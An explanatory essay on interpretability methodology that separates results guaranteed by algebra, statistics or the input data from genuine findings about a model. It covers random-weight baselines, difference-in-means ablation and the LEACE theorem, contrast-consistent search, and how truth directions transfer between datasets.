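# Telling Properties of an Interpretability Method Apart from Properties of the Model

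## What does it mean for a finding to belong to the method?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers look for places where a network represents something, such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a sentence, and for the mechanisms that use those representations. Most of their tools come from linear algebra and statistics, and some of these tools return a tidy result on almost any collection of vectors, including vectors from a network that has learned nothing. Such a result belongs to the method, though it can look exactly like a discovery about the network. Several well-known findings have turned out to be partly or wholly of this kind.

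### The tools, in two dimensions

Almost all interpretability work starts from activations. At every layer, a language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each position in its input (roughly, each word). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers mainly study the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a shared channel to which each component adds its output. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a network's activations average (4, 5) on positive film reviews and (1, 1) on negative ones.

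A direction is a vector of length one in this space, such as (0.6, 0.8). We read an activation along a direction by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. Along (0.6, 0.8), the activation (4, 5) gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the activation (1, 1) gives 1.4.

That direction comes from the difference in means, which is the average activation of one class minus the average of the other. Here the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8).

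A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from activations. It learns one weight per entry and a threshold. Here, weights of (1, 0) with a threshold of 2.5 would separate the two averages, since their first entries are 4 and 1. The difference in means separates them equally well but uses a different direction.

Rank-one ablation removes every activation's component along a single direction. For the average at (4, 5), that component is 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.84, 5.12), which leaves (0.16, −0.12). For the average at (1, 1), it is (0.84, 1.12), which also leaves (0.16, −0.12), so the two averages are now equal.

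A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to a model's activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Adding (3, 4) to the average negative activation, (1, 1), gives the average positive one, (4, 5). The researcher hopes the model then writes something more cheerful.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. With a dictionary of (1, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, −1), it could rebuild (4, 5) as 1 × (1, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8), without using the last entry. Each entry, together with the strength at which it fires, is called a latent. Actual dictionaries are far bigger. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly used dictionaries with 64 times as many entries as the activation has numbers,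 and let 32 latents fire at once.

Directions and latents are outputs of a method, whereas a feature is part of the model. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. They warn that even if a direction steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, it may not be the only way the model represents refusal, and it may capture only part of that representation.

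### A dead fish and an untrained network

The best-known case of a method producing its own finding comes from neuroscience. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. The salmon came from a fish market and went into the scanner an hour after it was bought, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*.

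This type of scan divides the volume into small cells called voxels, and the software tests separately whether each voxel's signal rises while the photographs are showing. The salmon's scan had 8,064 voxels. The team used a threshold of p < 0.001, which pure noise passes about one time in a thousand, so noise alone should produce about eight positives. Sixteen voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. This is not very surprising, because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise and false positives therefore tend to cluster.

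The remedy is a multiple-comparison correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest version, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so an overall rate of 5% would require each voxel to pass at about 0.000006. Bennett's team used two less strict corrections. One limits the chance of any false positive, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the hits. Under both, no active voxels remained, even at a lax setting of 25%. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of the 260 brain-imaging studies that the journal *NeuroImage* published in 2008 had applied no such correction.

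Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran the same kind of test on a neural network. They took BERT, a much-studied language model from 2018, and replaced its trained weights with random ones, so that it had learned nothing about films or English. They fed it 300 sentences from reviews on the film site IMDb, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for sentiment in two ordinary ways. First, they checked the activations' principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and found that several correlated with the sentiment labels. They also trained a simple probe to predict sentiment, and it beat chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

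A multiple-comparison correction deals with only part of this. An activation in the standard BERT has 768 numbers, so an analyst with 300 sentences can extract up to 299 components. If the analyst tests each one at the usual 5% level, about 15 will pass by chance. Correction removes these chance correlations, but it doesn't change the probe's result, which comes from testing a single classifier once on held-out sentences. A larger sample would not remove that result either.

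A probe can find sentiment in a network with random weights because each word enters the network as the same random vector every time. The average over a sentence therefore retains some information about which words went in. Sentences containing "awful" have averages shifted slightly in a similar direction, and the probe learns to recognize that shift. The sentiment information it finds is real, but it was already in the reviews before BERT processed them.

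### When a result counts as evidence

The same test applies to the fish and the network. A finding supports a claim about the model only if the finding would be less likely if the claim were false.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has learned to represent sentiment, and trains a probe to find out. The probe reaches the required accuracy 95% of the time whether or not the model has learned this, because the probe can classify sentiment from the words themselves. In 1,000 such experiments, 300 models would represent sentiment, and the probe would succeed on 285 of them. It would also succeed on 665 of the other 700. Models that represent sentiment would therefore account for 285 of the 950 successes and 15 of the 50 failures. Both proportions are 30%, so neither result would change the researcher's estimate.

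If probes succeed on only 5% of the models that lack the property, rather than 95%, there are 35 false successes beside the 285 true ones, and a success raises the probability of the claim from 30% to 89%. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim after a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the result's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. When both probabilities are 95%, the ratio is one and the result leaves the odds unchanged.

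Papers usually report something close to the numerator, such as that the probe worked or that the intervention changed the output. The denominator takes more thought, because a claim can be false in several ways. A significance test against chance covers only the case where activations and labels are unrelated, so it doesn't cover random BERT. A stand-in for "the claim is false" is called a null model, and choosing the right one is a subject in its own right.

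### Algebra, statistics and the input

A method artifact is a result that the analysis would produce whether or not the model has the property the result is taken to show. Such artifacts arise in three ways, and the remedies differ.

Some findings are guaranteed by algebra. Rank-one ablation along the difference in means made the two averages coincide in the example above, and it would do the same for any two averages, in any number of dimensions, from any network. Reporting that the averages merged therefore tells readers about the subtraction and nothing about the network. Training accuracy can be just as uninformative. With 300 sentences and 768 numbers per activation, a linear probe can perfectly fit any labels on its own training sentences, even labels chosen by coin flips, barring unlikely coincidences among the activations. This is why Méloux and colleagues scored theirs on held-out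 sentences. When algebra forces a result, more data of the same kind doesn't help, and the researcher has to measure something else.

Other artifacts are only likely, for statistical reasons. None of the salmon's voxels had to appear active, but with 8,064 tests it would have been surprising if none did. Correcting for multiple comparisons helps, and so does using fresh data, but the two are not interchangeable. Bennett and colleagues point out that correction does not fix a related error, in which an analyst selects the voxels with the highest correlations and then reports those correlations from the same data, which inflates them. The same inflation occurs when someone picks the best of many directions or latents and reports its score on the data used to pick it.

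In the remaining kind, which random BERT shows, the result is real and replicates but describes the input data rather than anything the network learned. Whether it counts as an artifact depends on the claim. The random BERT result shows that a probe can read sentiment from the activations, but it doesn't support the claim that BERT has learned to represent sentiment. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin. No layer differed significantly from 100 random versions of the network, although the later layers showed an upward trend.

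The result was less lopsided for geography. The same team trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produce in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The word embeddings alone, the vectors that enter the first layer, accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The figure fell to about 38% after layers with random weights, while the model's trained layers ended clearly above that. The gap between trained and random layers, rather than the trained model's score alone, is evidence that the layers contribute something. The embeddings were also trained, so the geographic information in them is something Pythia learned, even though it was already in the input to the layers.

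A tie with a random network does not refute the claim either. With part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on), only BERT's middle layers beat the random versions, but Méloux and colleagues caution against concluding that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is available from the words themselves and remains after they pass through random layers, so the experiment can't show that BERT's other layers produced it.

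### Earlier warnings

This problem was known before 2025. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues examined maps that highlight the pixels supposedly responsible for an image classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and drew the maps again. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation did not, even when the whole network was randomised. Those maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model, so an outline of a bird can look like an explanation even if no network has recognised the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the result of this check depends on the images, and that Guided Backpropagation passes it on purpose-built tasks where one of several objects determines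 the label.

In the same year, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) applied the same check to probes in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. They tested sentence encoders on simple linguistic questions, such as the tense of the main verb. One encoder with random weights, given ordinary pre-trained word vectors, scored 89.2% on tense, where guessing gives 50%. Training the same design to translate English into German raised the score to 90.5%.

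*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) suggests that much of this success comes from probes memorising which words and neighbours go with which tag when they have plenty of examples. On part-of-speech tags, probes reached about 94% accuracy on an untrained recurrent network and about 97% on the best trained one, while giving each word its most frequent tag scored 90%. When the probes' training data was cut to 1%, accuracy was still about 95% on the trained network but fell to about 75% on the untrained one, below the most-frequent-tag rule. The untrained network also preserved the identity of neighbouring words better than any of the trained ones did, which seems to help probes memorise.

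*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for this problem by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and training probes to predict it, which they could do only by memorising the tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its near-identical result on real tags was much weaker evidence about the network.

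*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for such baselines but objects to their design. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives a word the same random tag, so it may be too easy to be a fair comparison. Researchers still use control tasks, and now tailor them to the shortcut they suspect a probe could be using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), that shortcut was a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers under study performed better than this control.

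## Does erasing one direction show that truth is one direction?

Control tasks help researchers interpret a probe's success, but researchers also draw conclusions from a probe's failure. They remove a direction from the activations and train a new probe on what is left. If the new probe fails, they conclude that the direction held the information. For one popular choice of direction, though, the new probe fails almost regardless of what the network has learned. This caused some confusion in research on how language models represent truth.

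In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) examined contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for a truth direction without labels. He tested it on UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, an ordinary next-word predictor. On datasets where a supervised linear probe reached at least 90% accuracy, he took the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements and ablated that direction from every activation. The accuracy of CCS and the supervised probes fell to about 50%, or chance. Ablating the direction CCS had found had almost no effect. On UnifiedQA, new CCS probes scored 91% instead of 92%.

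Roger concluded that a single direction contains all the linearly available information about truth, and that CCS doesn't find this direction. Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, went further in a comment on Roger's post, saying the result suggested to him that there was "just functionally one truth-like feature/direction".

Another commenter, Farquhar, suspected that the result had little to do with language models and might be "more a fact about linear algebra" (*All of Seb Farquhar's Comments + Replies*). To show this, Farquhar randomly generated 100 positive and 100 negative points without using a network. Farquhar made two of the coordinates carry separate information about the label. Under the chosen probabilities, a threshold on one coordinate classifies 85% of points correctly, and a threshold on the other 90%. Yet after ablating the data along the difference in means, Farquhar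 could find no linear classifier with decent accuracy.

Roger agreed that nothing in the effect was specific to neural networks, but replied that it was "not trivial or generally true either", because there are datasets on which a classifier still works after the ablation. I think both of them were right, and the difference between them is in how one measures a probe's failure.

### Why the probe has to fail

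Rank-one ablation along the difference in means makes the two class averages equal, as it did for the film reviews in the previous section. This happens with any data. Ablation is linear, so averaging the ablated activations gives the same result as ablating their average. The gap between the class averages after ablation is therefore the difference in means with its own direction removed, which is zero.

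*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear probe for a label can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activation. A constant guess is the same whatever the activation, such as "50% likely to be true". A loss is a penalty for error, and it is convex if the penalty for the average of several predictions is never larger than the average of their penalties. For example, squared error is convex. If the right answer is 1, predictions of 0 and 1 incur penalties of 1 and 0, which average 0.5, while a prediction of 0.5 incurs only 0.25. Cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises, is also convex.

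To prove that equal means suffice, consider any linear predictor's predictions for one class. Because the loss is convex, the average loss on that class is at least what it would be if every member got the class's average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, that average is its prediction at the class mean. If all classes have the same mean, this prediction is the same for all of them, so the predictor does no better than always predicting that value.

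The converse holds because a probe can always use unequal class means to beat a constant guess. The argument starts from a probe whose weights are all zero and which predicts the class base rates for every input. The slope of its cross-entropy with respect to the weights for class i is pᵢ(m − mᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of examples in the class, mᵢ is the class mean and m is the overall mean. If some class mean differs from the overall mean, this slope is not zero, so a small step downhill gives a lower cross-entropy than the constant guess.

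So logistic regression learns weights of zero when it is fitted to activations with the difference in means ablated. If half the statements are true, it scores 50%. The same would happen to a sentiment probe on the randomly initialised BERT from the previous section. On new statements, the means differ slightly from those used to compute the direction, so a new probe trained on these statements might find a small remaining difference between the true and false ones.

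The theorem doesn't strictly cover CCS, which never minimises a loss against the labels. But when the two classes have equal means, every linear score, including one from CCS, has the same average on true and false statements. CCS could then beat chance only if its scores had differently shaped distributions in the two classes.

The fall to 50% was thus almost certain whether the model represented truth with one feature or several, so it doesn't favour either. The high accuracy before the ablation could still be evidence about the model, but only if it exceeds the baselines that any probe needs.

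### More classes, more directions

The argument extends to any number of classes. With k classes, subtracting one class mean from each of the others gives k − 1 differences, and removing the space they span makes all k means equal. Linear erasure therefore never needs more than k − 1 dimensions, and it needs fewer if some of the differences are linear combinations of others.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT using 18 tags, which removed 17 dimensions. That number depends on the tagging scheme, so it doesn't show that BERT stores parts of speech in a 17-dimensional space. With 12 coarser tags, erasure would have removed at most 11 dimensions from the same network. Likewise, Roger needed one direction to erase "truth", but a researcher who sorted statements into true, false and undecidable could need two in the same model.

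Numerical labels behave similarly. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proved that removing one direction from the activations is enough to stop a linear regression from using them to predict a single number. That direction is the covariance between the activations and the number, which measures how strongly each entry of the activations varies with the number. With two classes, the covariance points the same way as the difference in means. By this test, a city's latitude is also one direction.

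### Two features and one erased direction

Suppose a network has two features that carry information about whether a statement is true. The first averages 1 on true statements and −1 on false ones, and the second averages 0.5 and −0.5. Each has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold at zero on the first feature is right 84% of the time, since it fails only when the noise exceeds one standard deviation in the wrong direction. The same threshold on the second feature is right 69% of the time, since half a standard deviation is enough to cause a mistake. The best combination of the two puts each class mean √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 standard deviations from the boundary and is right about 87% of the time.

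The difference in means is (2, 1). Ablating it leaves a single number for each statement, (2 × second − first)/√5. This number averages (2 × 0.5 − 1)/√5 = 0 on true statements and also 0 on false ones. Since the noise is the same in both classes, the two classes now have identical distributions, and no classifier can do better than 50%.

The network has two truth features, though someone who saw only the drop from 87% to 50% might infer that it had one. The ablation removed the combination of the two features that goes with the label and left much of the rest. A linear regression on the remaining number still recovers 64% of the second coordinate's variance.

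Ablating only the first coordinate would have left the second untouched, with its accuracy of 69%. Similarly, *Null It Out* (2020) notes that after researchers remove a direction that a classifier has learned, new classifiers can often still recover the label, because several directions may each capture part of it.

### Reading a direction and removing it

The direction that best predicts a label can also differ from the direction whose removal hides that label. *LEACE* gives an example with four points, and the table adds what remains after each kind of ablation, ignoring scale.

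| Label | Point | Second minus first | Left after ablating "second minus first" | Left after ablating the difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| False | (1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| True | (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| False | (−1, −2) | −1 | −3 | −1 |

The second coordinate minus the first predicts the label perfectly, so a good probe will find the direction (−1, 1). Ablating that direction leaves the sum of the coordinates, and a threshold at 2 on the sum still classifies three of the four points correctly. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the difference in means points along the second coordinate. Ablating the second coordinate instead leaves only the first, which has no relation to the label.

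As a classifier, however, the second coordinate gets only three of the four points right. The direction therefore "contains all linearly available information" only in the sense that no linear information remains once it is erased. A probe on the full activation can obtain more than this direction alone provides. Roger made the same distinction when a reader asked why logistic regression doesn't find the special direction, explaining that a classifier is trained to find a direction that classifies well, not one whose removal makes other classifiers fail.

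Alex Mennen, commenting on Roger's post, gave a formula that connects the two directions. If a weighted sum with weights v gives the label exactly, the direction to remove is Σv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. For the four points, Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying Σ by the weights (−1, 1) gives (0, 1), the direction of the difference in means. Mennen added that if the activations are normally distributed and the label depends only on the weighted sum, removing Σv also destroys nonlinear information about the label.

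This accounts for much of the contrast between 91% and 50%. Roger gave an extreme example in which all true statements sit at (1, 1, …, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1). Every coordinate is then a perfect classifier, and ablating any one of them leaves the others intact. Ablating the shared direction (1, 1, …, 1) sends every point to zero. Mennen and Roger disagreed over whether to call such data redundant, but the example shows that one ablation can remove a label that can be read from any of many coordinates.

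### What can survive equal means

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues proposed projecting out the difference in means. They found the procedure effective in practice but warned that in theory it can perform quite poorly, because a few outliers can drag a mean away from most of its points. Their warning is about accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee about loss that Belrose and colleagues later proved for the same procedure.

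Suppose one coordinate remains after an ablation. On true statements it equals 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1, so its average is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. On false statements it equals −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1, so its average is also 0. A threshold at zero still classifies 90% of the statements correctly.

The theorem still holds because accuracy is not a convex loss. Accuracy treats a miss by 9 the same as a miss by 1, whereas squared error penalizes the larger miss far more. If we code true as 1 and false as −1, and predict the label by multiplying the coordinate by a weight w, the expected squared error is 0.9(1 − w)² + 0.1(1 + 9w)² = 1 + 9w², so any nonzero weight increases the loss. Logistic regression would also give a weight of zero and 50% accuracy, even though a simple threshold classifies 90% of the same data correctly.

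Farquhar's own data contain a milder case. With the probabilities in that simulation, the best threshold on what remains after the ablation is 62.5% accurate, well below the original 85% and 90% but above chance. Roger suggested that, when the measure is accuracy, it would be better to equalise something like the median than the mean.

Information can also survive in a form that no linear classifier can use well. If true statements lie at 1 or −1 with equal probability and false ones lie at 0, both groups average zero, but their distance from zero always distinguishes them. A neural network can easily compute that distance, so a model's later layers might still recover a label after linear erasure. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone without detailed knowledge of how the data arose can block every nonlinear predictor and leave the activations undamaged.

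Equal averages over a whole dataset don't imply equal averages within its parts, either. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations on short biographies, then tested a classifier that predicts each person's profession. The rate at which it recognised members of a profession differed between women and men by 0.198 before the erasure, on a summary measure across professions, and by 0.084 afterwards. When they retrained the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158. Erasure guarantees only that the average activations for all women and all men are equal, so female nurses' activations can still differ on average from those of male nurses.

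### Does a fall to chance show necessity?

Researchers still use erasure to support claims about truth. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how 11 language models represent whether an answer is correct. Its linear probes had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.97 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

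They then applied an erasure method called RLACE to five of the models, and AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. From this they conclude that the subspace they identified is necessary for detecting correctness, not a redundant correlate.

In RLACE, Ravfogel and colleagues treat erasure as a game between two players. One chooses weights to predict the label from the activations, and the other chooses a projection that removes at most a set number of dimensions and makes the prediction as bad as possible. They had no exact formula for classification, so they let the second player remove directions partially and improved the two players' choices in small, alternating steps.

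With two classes, the LEACE theorem implies that the second player can always reduce the first to a constant guess by removing the difference in means. If the projection may remove only one direction, it must remove this one, because any linear edit that achieves linear erasure must send the difference in means to zero. A fully successful one-dimensional run of RLACE is therefore the same operation as Roger's ablation.

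The direction is necessary in the narrow sense that linear detectors fail without it, but the same would hold for any two-class label that a probe can read, such as whether an answer mentions a city. The result doesn't rule out redundancy, because Roger's example with identical coordinates is as redundant as data can be, and one ablation still removes all the information. It also doesn't rule out that the probe reads a correlate of truth, since erasing the label's direction would also have defeated a probe that read the length of the answers. Cho and colleagues have better evidence on that point, because a probe using only length had an AUC of 0.54, while their probe reached 0.926 on unseen paraphrases.

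They concede that successful erasure can't distinguish a one-dimensional mechanism from an eight-dimensional one, because removing one direction is enough to erase any binary linear concept. They found their subspace of two to eight dimensions with partial least squares, which picks directions by their covariance with the label. For a single two-class label, the first direction is the difference in means, so erasing the subspace would bring linear probes to chance at any of those sizes.

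The AUC figures confirm that RLACE's search worked. A harder test would be to fit the direction on one dataset and erase it from another, because the theorem applies only to means that the researcher has measured. The detector is the researchers' own classifier, so its failure is not evidence about whether the model uses the direction when it answers questions. Cho and colleagues use separate interventions, including steering, to test that.

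### Watching the model instead of the probe

Algebra doesn't determine how a model behaves after an erasure, so that behaviour can be informative. Belrose and colleagues removed linear part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models, working from the first layer to the last because each edit changes what later layers receive. They then measured how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of text, where fewer bits mean better prediction. The erasure raised LLaMA 7B's figure from 0.69 bits to 1.73, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. If the model had not used the part-of-speech information, removing it should also have done little harm.

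The size of the effect is harder to interpret because it also depends on what else the erasure method disturbs. Another method, SAL, erases the same label information as LEACE but pushed LLaMA 7B to 3.24 bits. The four points in the table illustrate how such methods can differ. An ordinary projection sets the second coordinate to zero, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces it with the first coordinate, which carries no information about the label but partly predicts the second coordinate, so the change is 1. In general, LEACE whitens the activations, removes the directions that correlate with the label, and reverses the whitening. Because LEACE erased the same information with less than half the increase, more than half of the increase under SAL was avoidable damage.

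Even LEACE may do more than remove a concept. After it erased part-of-speech information from Pythia 12B, a model from another family, the model's loss was 3.20 bits, worse than the 2.66 bits from predicting with token frequencies alone. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make predictions worse than ignoring context would, so some of the harm probably comes from giving the model's layers inputs unlike those in training.

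The choice of method can also change where a concept appears to matter. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11, while repeated erasure, which removes one set of classifier directions after another, had its largest at layer 6. Repeated erasure had removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, yet a probe could still predict the tags more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

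## What evidence is there that a model has a truth direction?

Erasing the difference in means makes new probes fail on almost any data, so evidence for a truth direction has to come from results that could have turned out differently. The two main results researchers have offered are that a search without labels can find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and that a direction fitted on one kind of statement often works on another.

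### A search without labels

CCS, the method Roger tested, starts with yes-or-no questions. The researcher turns each question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Exactly one statement is true, and CCS relies on that fact without using the correct answer.

The researcher runs the model on both statements and records the activations. They then normalise the "Yes" set and the "No" set separately, subtracting the set's mean for each entry and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a probe could just detect the last word, giving every "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and every "No" statement a probability of 0.

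A linear probe then assigns each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The term (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² penalises inconsistency, since the probabilities of two opposite answers should add up to 1. The term min(p⁺, p⁻)² penalises hedging. A probe that always output 0.5 would be consistent but have a loss of 0.25. The best constant output is 0.4, with a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, while the confident pair 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025.

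Any property that belongs to exactly one statement in each pair would satisfy this loss as well as truth does. CCS also doesn't always satisfy it on new data. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, the loss on test statements was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than the constant answer. The probes often rated both statements in a pair as true, or both as false, but they still classified well because they usually rated the true statement higher.

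### How well does an untrained probe do?

A probe that gets every answer right has the same CCS loss as one that gets every answer wrong. The original evaluation therefore reversed all of a probe's predictions if its accuracy was below 50%, which uses one bit of information from the labels. Roger applied the same rule to untrained, randomly drawn directions, which averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets.

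The reversal rule explains very little of this. On 1,000 questions, a direction unrelated to the labels would usually score within two or three points of 50%, and reversing the low scores would raise the average to about 51%. Most of the remaining 24 points must come from the activations. The activations for the two answers differ so much along label-related directions that even a random direction usually picks up some of the difference. Comparing CCS with a random probe therefore measures how much CCS's training adds. Measuring how much the model's training adds requires a comparison with a network that has random weights.

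Collin Burns replied that CCS still did much better, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth. Burns doubted that random directions would do so well on most models and datasets, but agreed that future work should report them as a baseline.

### The pairs matter more than the loss

The original CCS experiments also tested simpler methods on the same pairs. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for taking the first principal component of the differences between paired activations and 69.8% for a method based on linear discriminant analysis. Neither simpler method uses the CCS loss, so most of the performance comes from constructing and normalising the pairs.

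The principal component does well partly because its objective is similar to that of CCS. Let X and Y be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction. The principal component maximises the variance of their difference. Normalisation gives both scores an average of zero, so this variance is E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY], where E denotes an average. It is large when the scores are extreme and have opposite signs, which is roughly when the CCS loss is low. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later reformulated CCS itself as an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution, and obtained similar performance.

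Using the pairs also assumes that the labels are roughly balanced. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that the original experiments used equal numbers of yes and no answers, and that imbalance can stop CCS from working. Suppose the difference between paired activations is +d along a truth direction when the answer is yes and −d when it is no. With balanced answers, the variance of this difference is d². If 90% of the answers are yes, subtracting the means removes most of the difference, and the variance falls to 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 × d² = 0.36d². An unrelated feature may then vary more than the truth feature.

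CCS is some evidence that true and false answers differ conspicuously inside these models, but it doesn't show what the difference represents. A single CCS probe trained on all of Roger's datasets did about as well as separate probes for each, which is encouraging. But adding a phrase like "That's right!" after the answer sometimes sharply lowered accuracy at GPT-J's last layer.

### Does the direction transfer?

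A stronger test is to fit a direction on one dataset and measure its accuracy on another. Algebra does not guarantee high accuracy on the second dataset. If activations were random vectors, a direction fitted on statements about cities would score about 50% on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran this test on LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta. They wrote short, uncontroversial statements, including 1,496 about cities ("The city of Zagreb is in Japan"), 354 about Spanish translations and 3,960 comparing two numbers. They took activations from layer 13 at the final full stop and fitted directions by logistic regression, difference in means and CCS. With each method, a direction fitted only on number comparisons classified the statements about Spanish translations as true or false with at least 92% accuracy.

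Language models predict text, so the direction might have tracked how likely a statement was instead of whether it was true. To check, Marks and Tegmark collected 10,000 nonfactual texts that ended in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. Probes trained to distinguish the two kinds of text beat chance on some truth datasets but generally did poorly, especially where likelier statements were not more often true.

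A classifier could also predict the labels from the wording of the statements. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences of the same statements, without a language model. They reached 97–99% accuracy on the number comparisons, so a probe's success within those datasets is weak evidence about the model. On the city statements, they were near chance. The table compares these classifiers with difference-in-means probes on two sizes of Llama 2 when both had to transfer to another dataset.

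| Fitted on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Spanish translations with "not" | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities | Cities with "not" | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

Wording can't explain the probes' success in the top two rows, but it probably explains much of the 13B model's failure in the bottom row. A large first number makes "larger than" statements likely to be true and "smaller than" statements likely to be false, so a classifier that relies on the first number's size gets the new statements backwards. Fitting the classifier on both forms removes this cue.

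A network with random weights does not reproduce the truth result either. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, randomised the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and trained four kinds of probe on true and false statements about animal classes. AUC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. Probes on the randomised BERT did much better on sentiment, probably because single words indicate sentiment more often than they indicate whether a statement is true.

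### Why negation needs a second direction

The cities row of the table shows that transfer to negated statements can fail. Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for statements about cities with and without "not" were nearly perpendicular. They suggested that a model might represent both truth and another feature that correlates with truth in only some datasets.

Suppose one feature is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and another is 2 when the city and country belong together and −2 when they don't. "Paris is in France" is then (1, 2), and "Paris is in Japan" is (−1, −2). Subtracting the false statement from the true one gives (2, 4). For negated statements, the true "Paris is not in Japan" is (1, −2), and the false "Paris is not in France" is (−1, 2). A probe that scores statements along (2, 4) gives the true one 2 − 8 = −6 and the false one −2 + 8 = 6, so it gets both wrong.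 The true-minus-false difference for the negated statements is (2, −4). Adding the two differences gives (4, 0), which lies along the truth feature alone.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) described two directions in several models. A general direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not", while a polarity-dependent direction reverses when "not" appears. Using this structure, they classified simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy.

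The finding is that the general direction works on new facts. The two-dimensional subspace is not a finding in itself, since any two directions that aren't parallel span a plane. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested how well directions work on new facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but only 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated facts.

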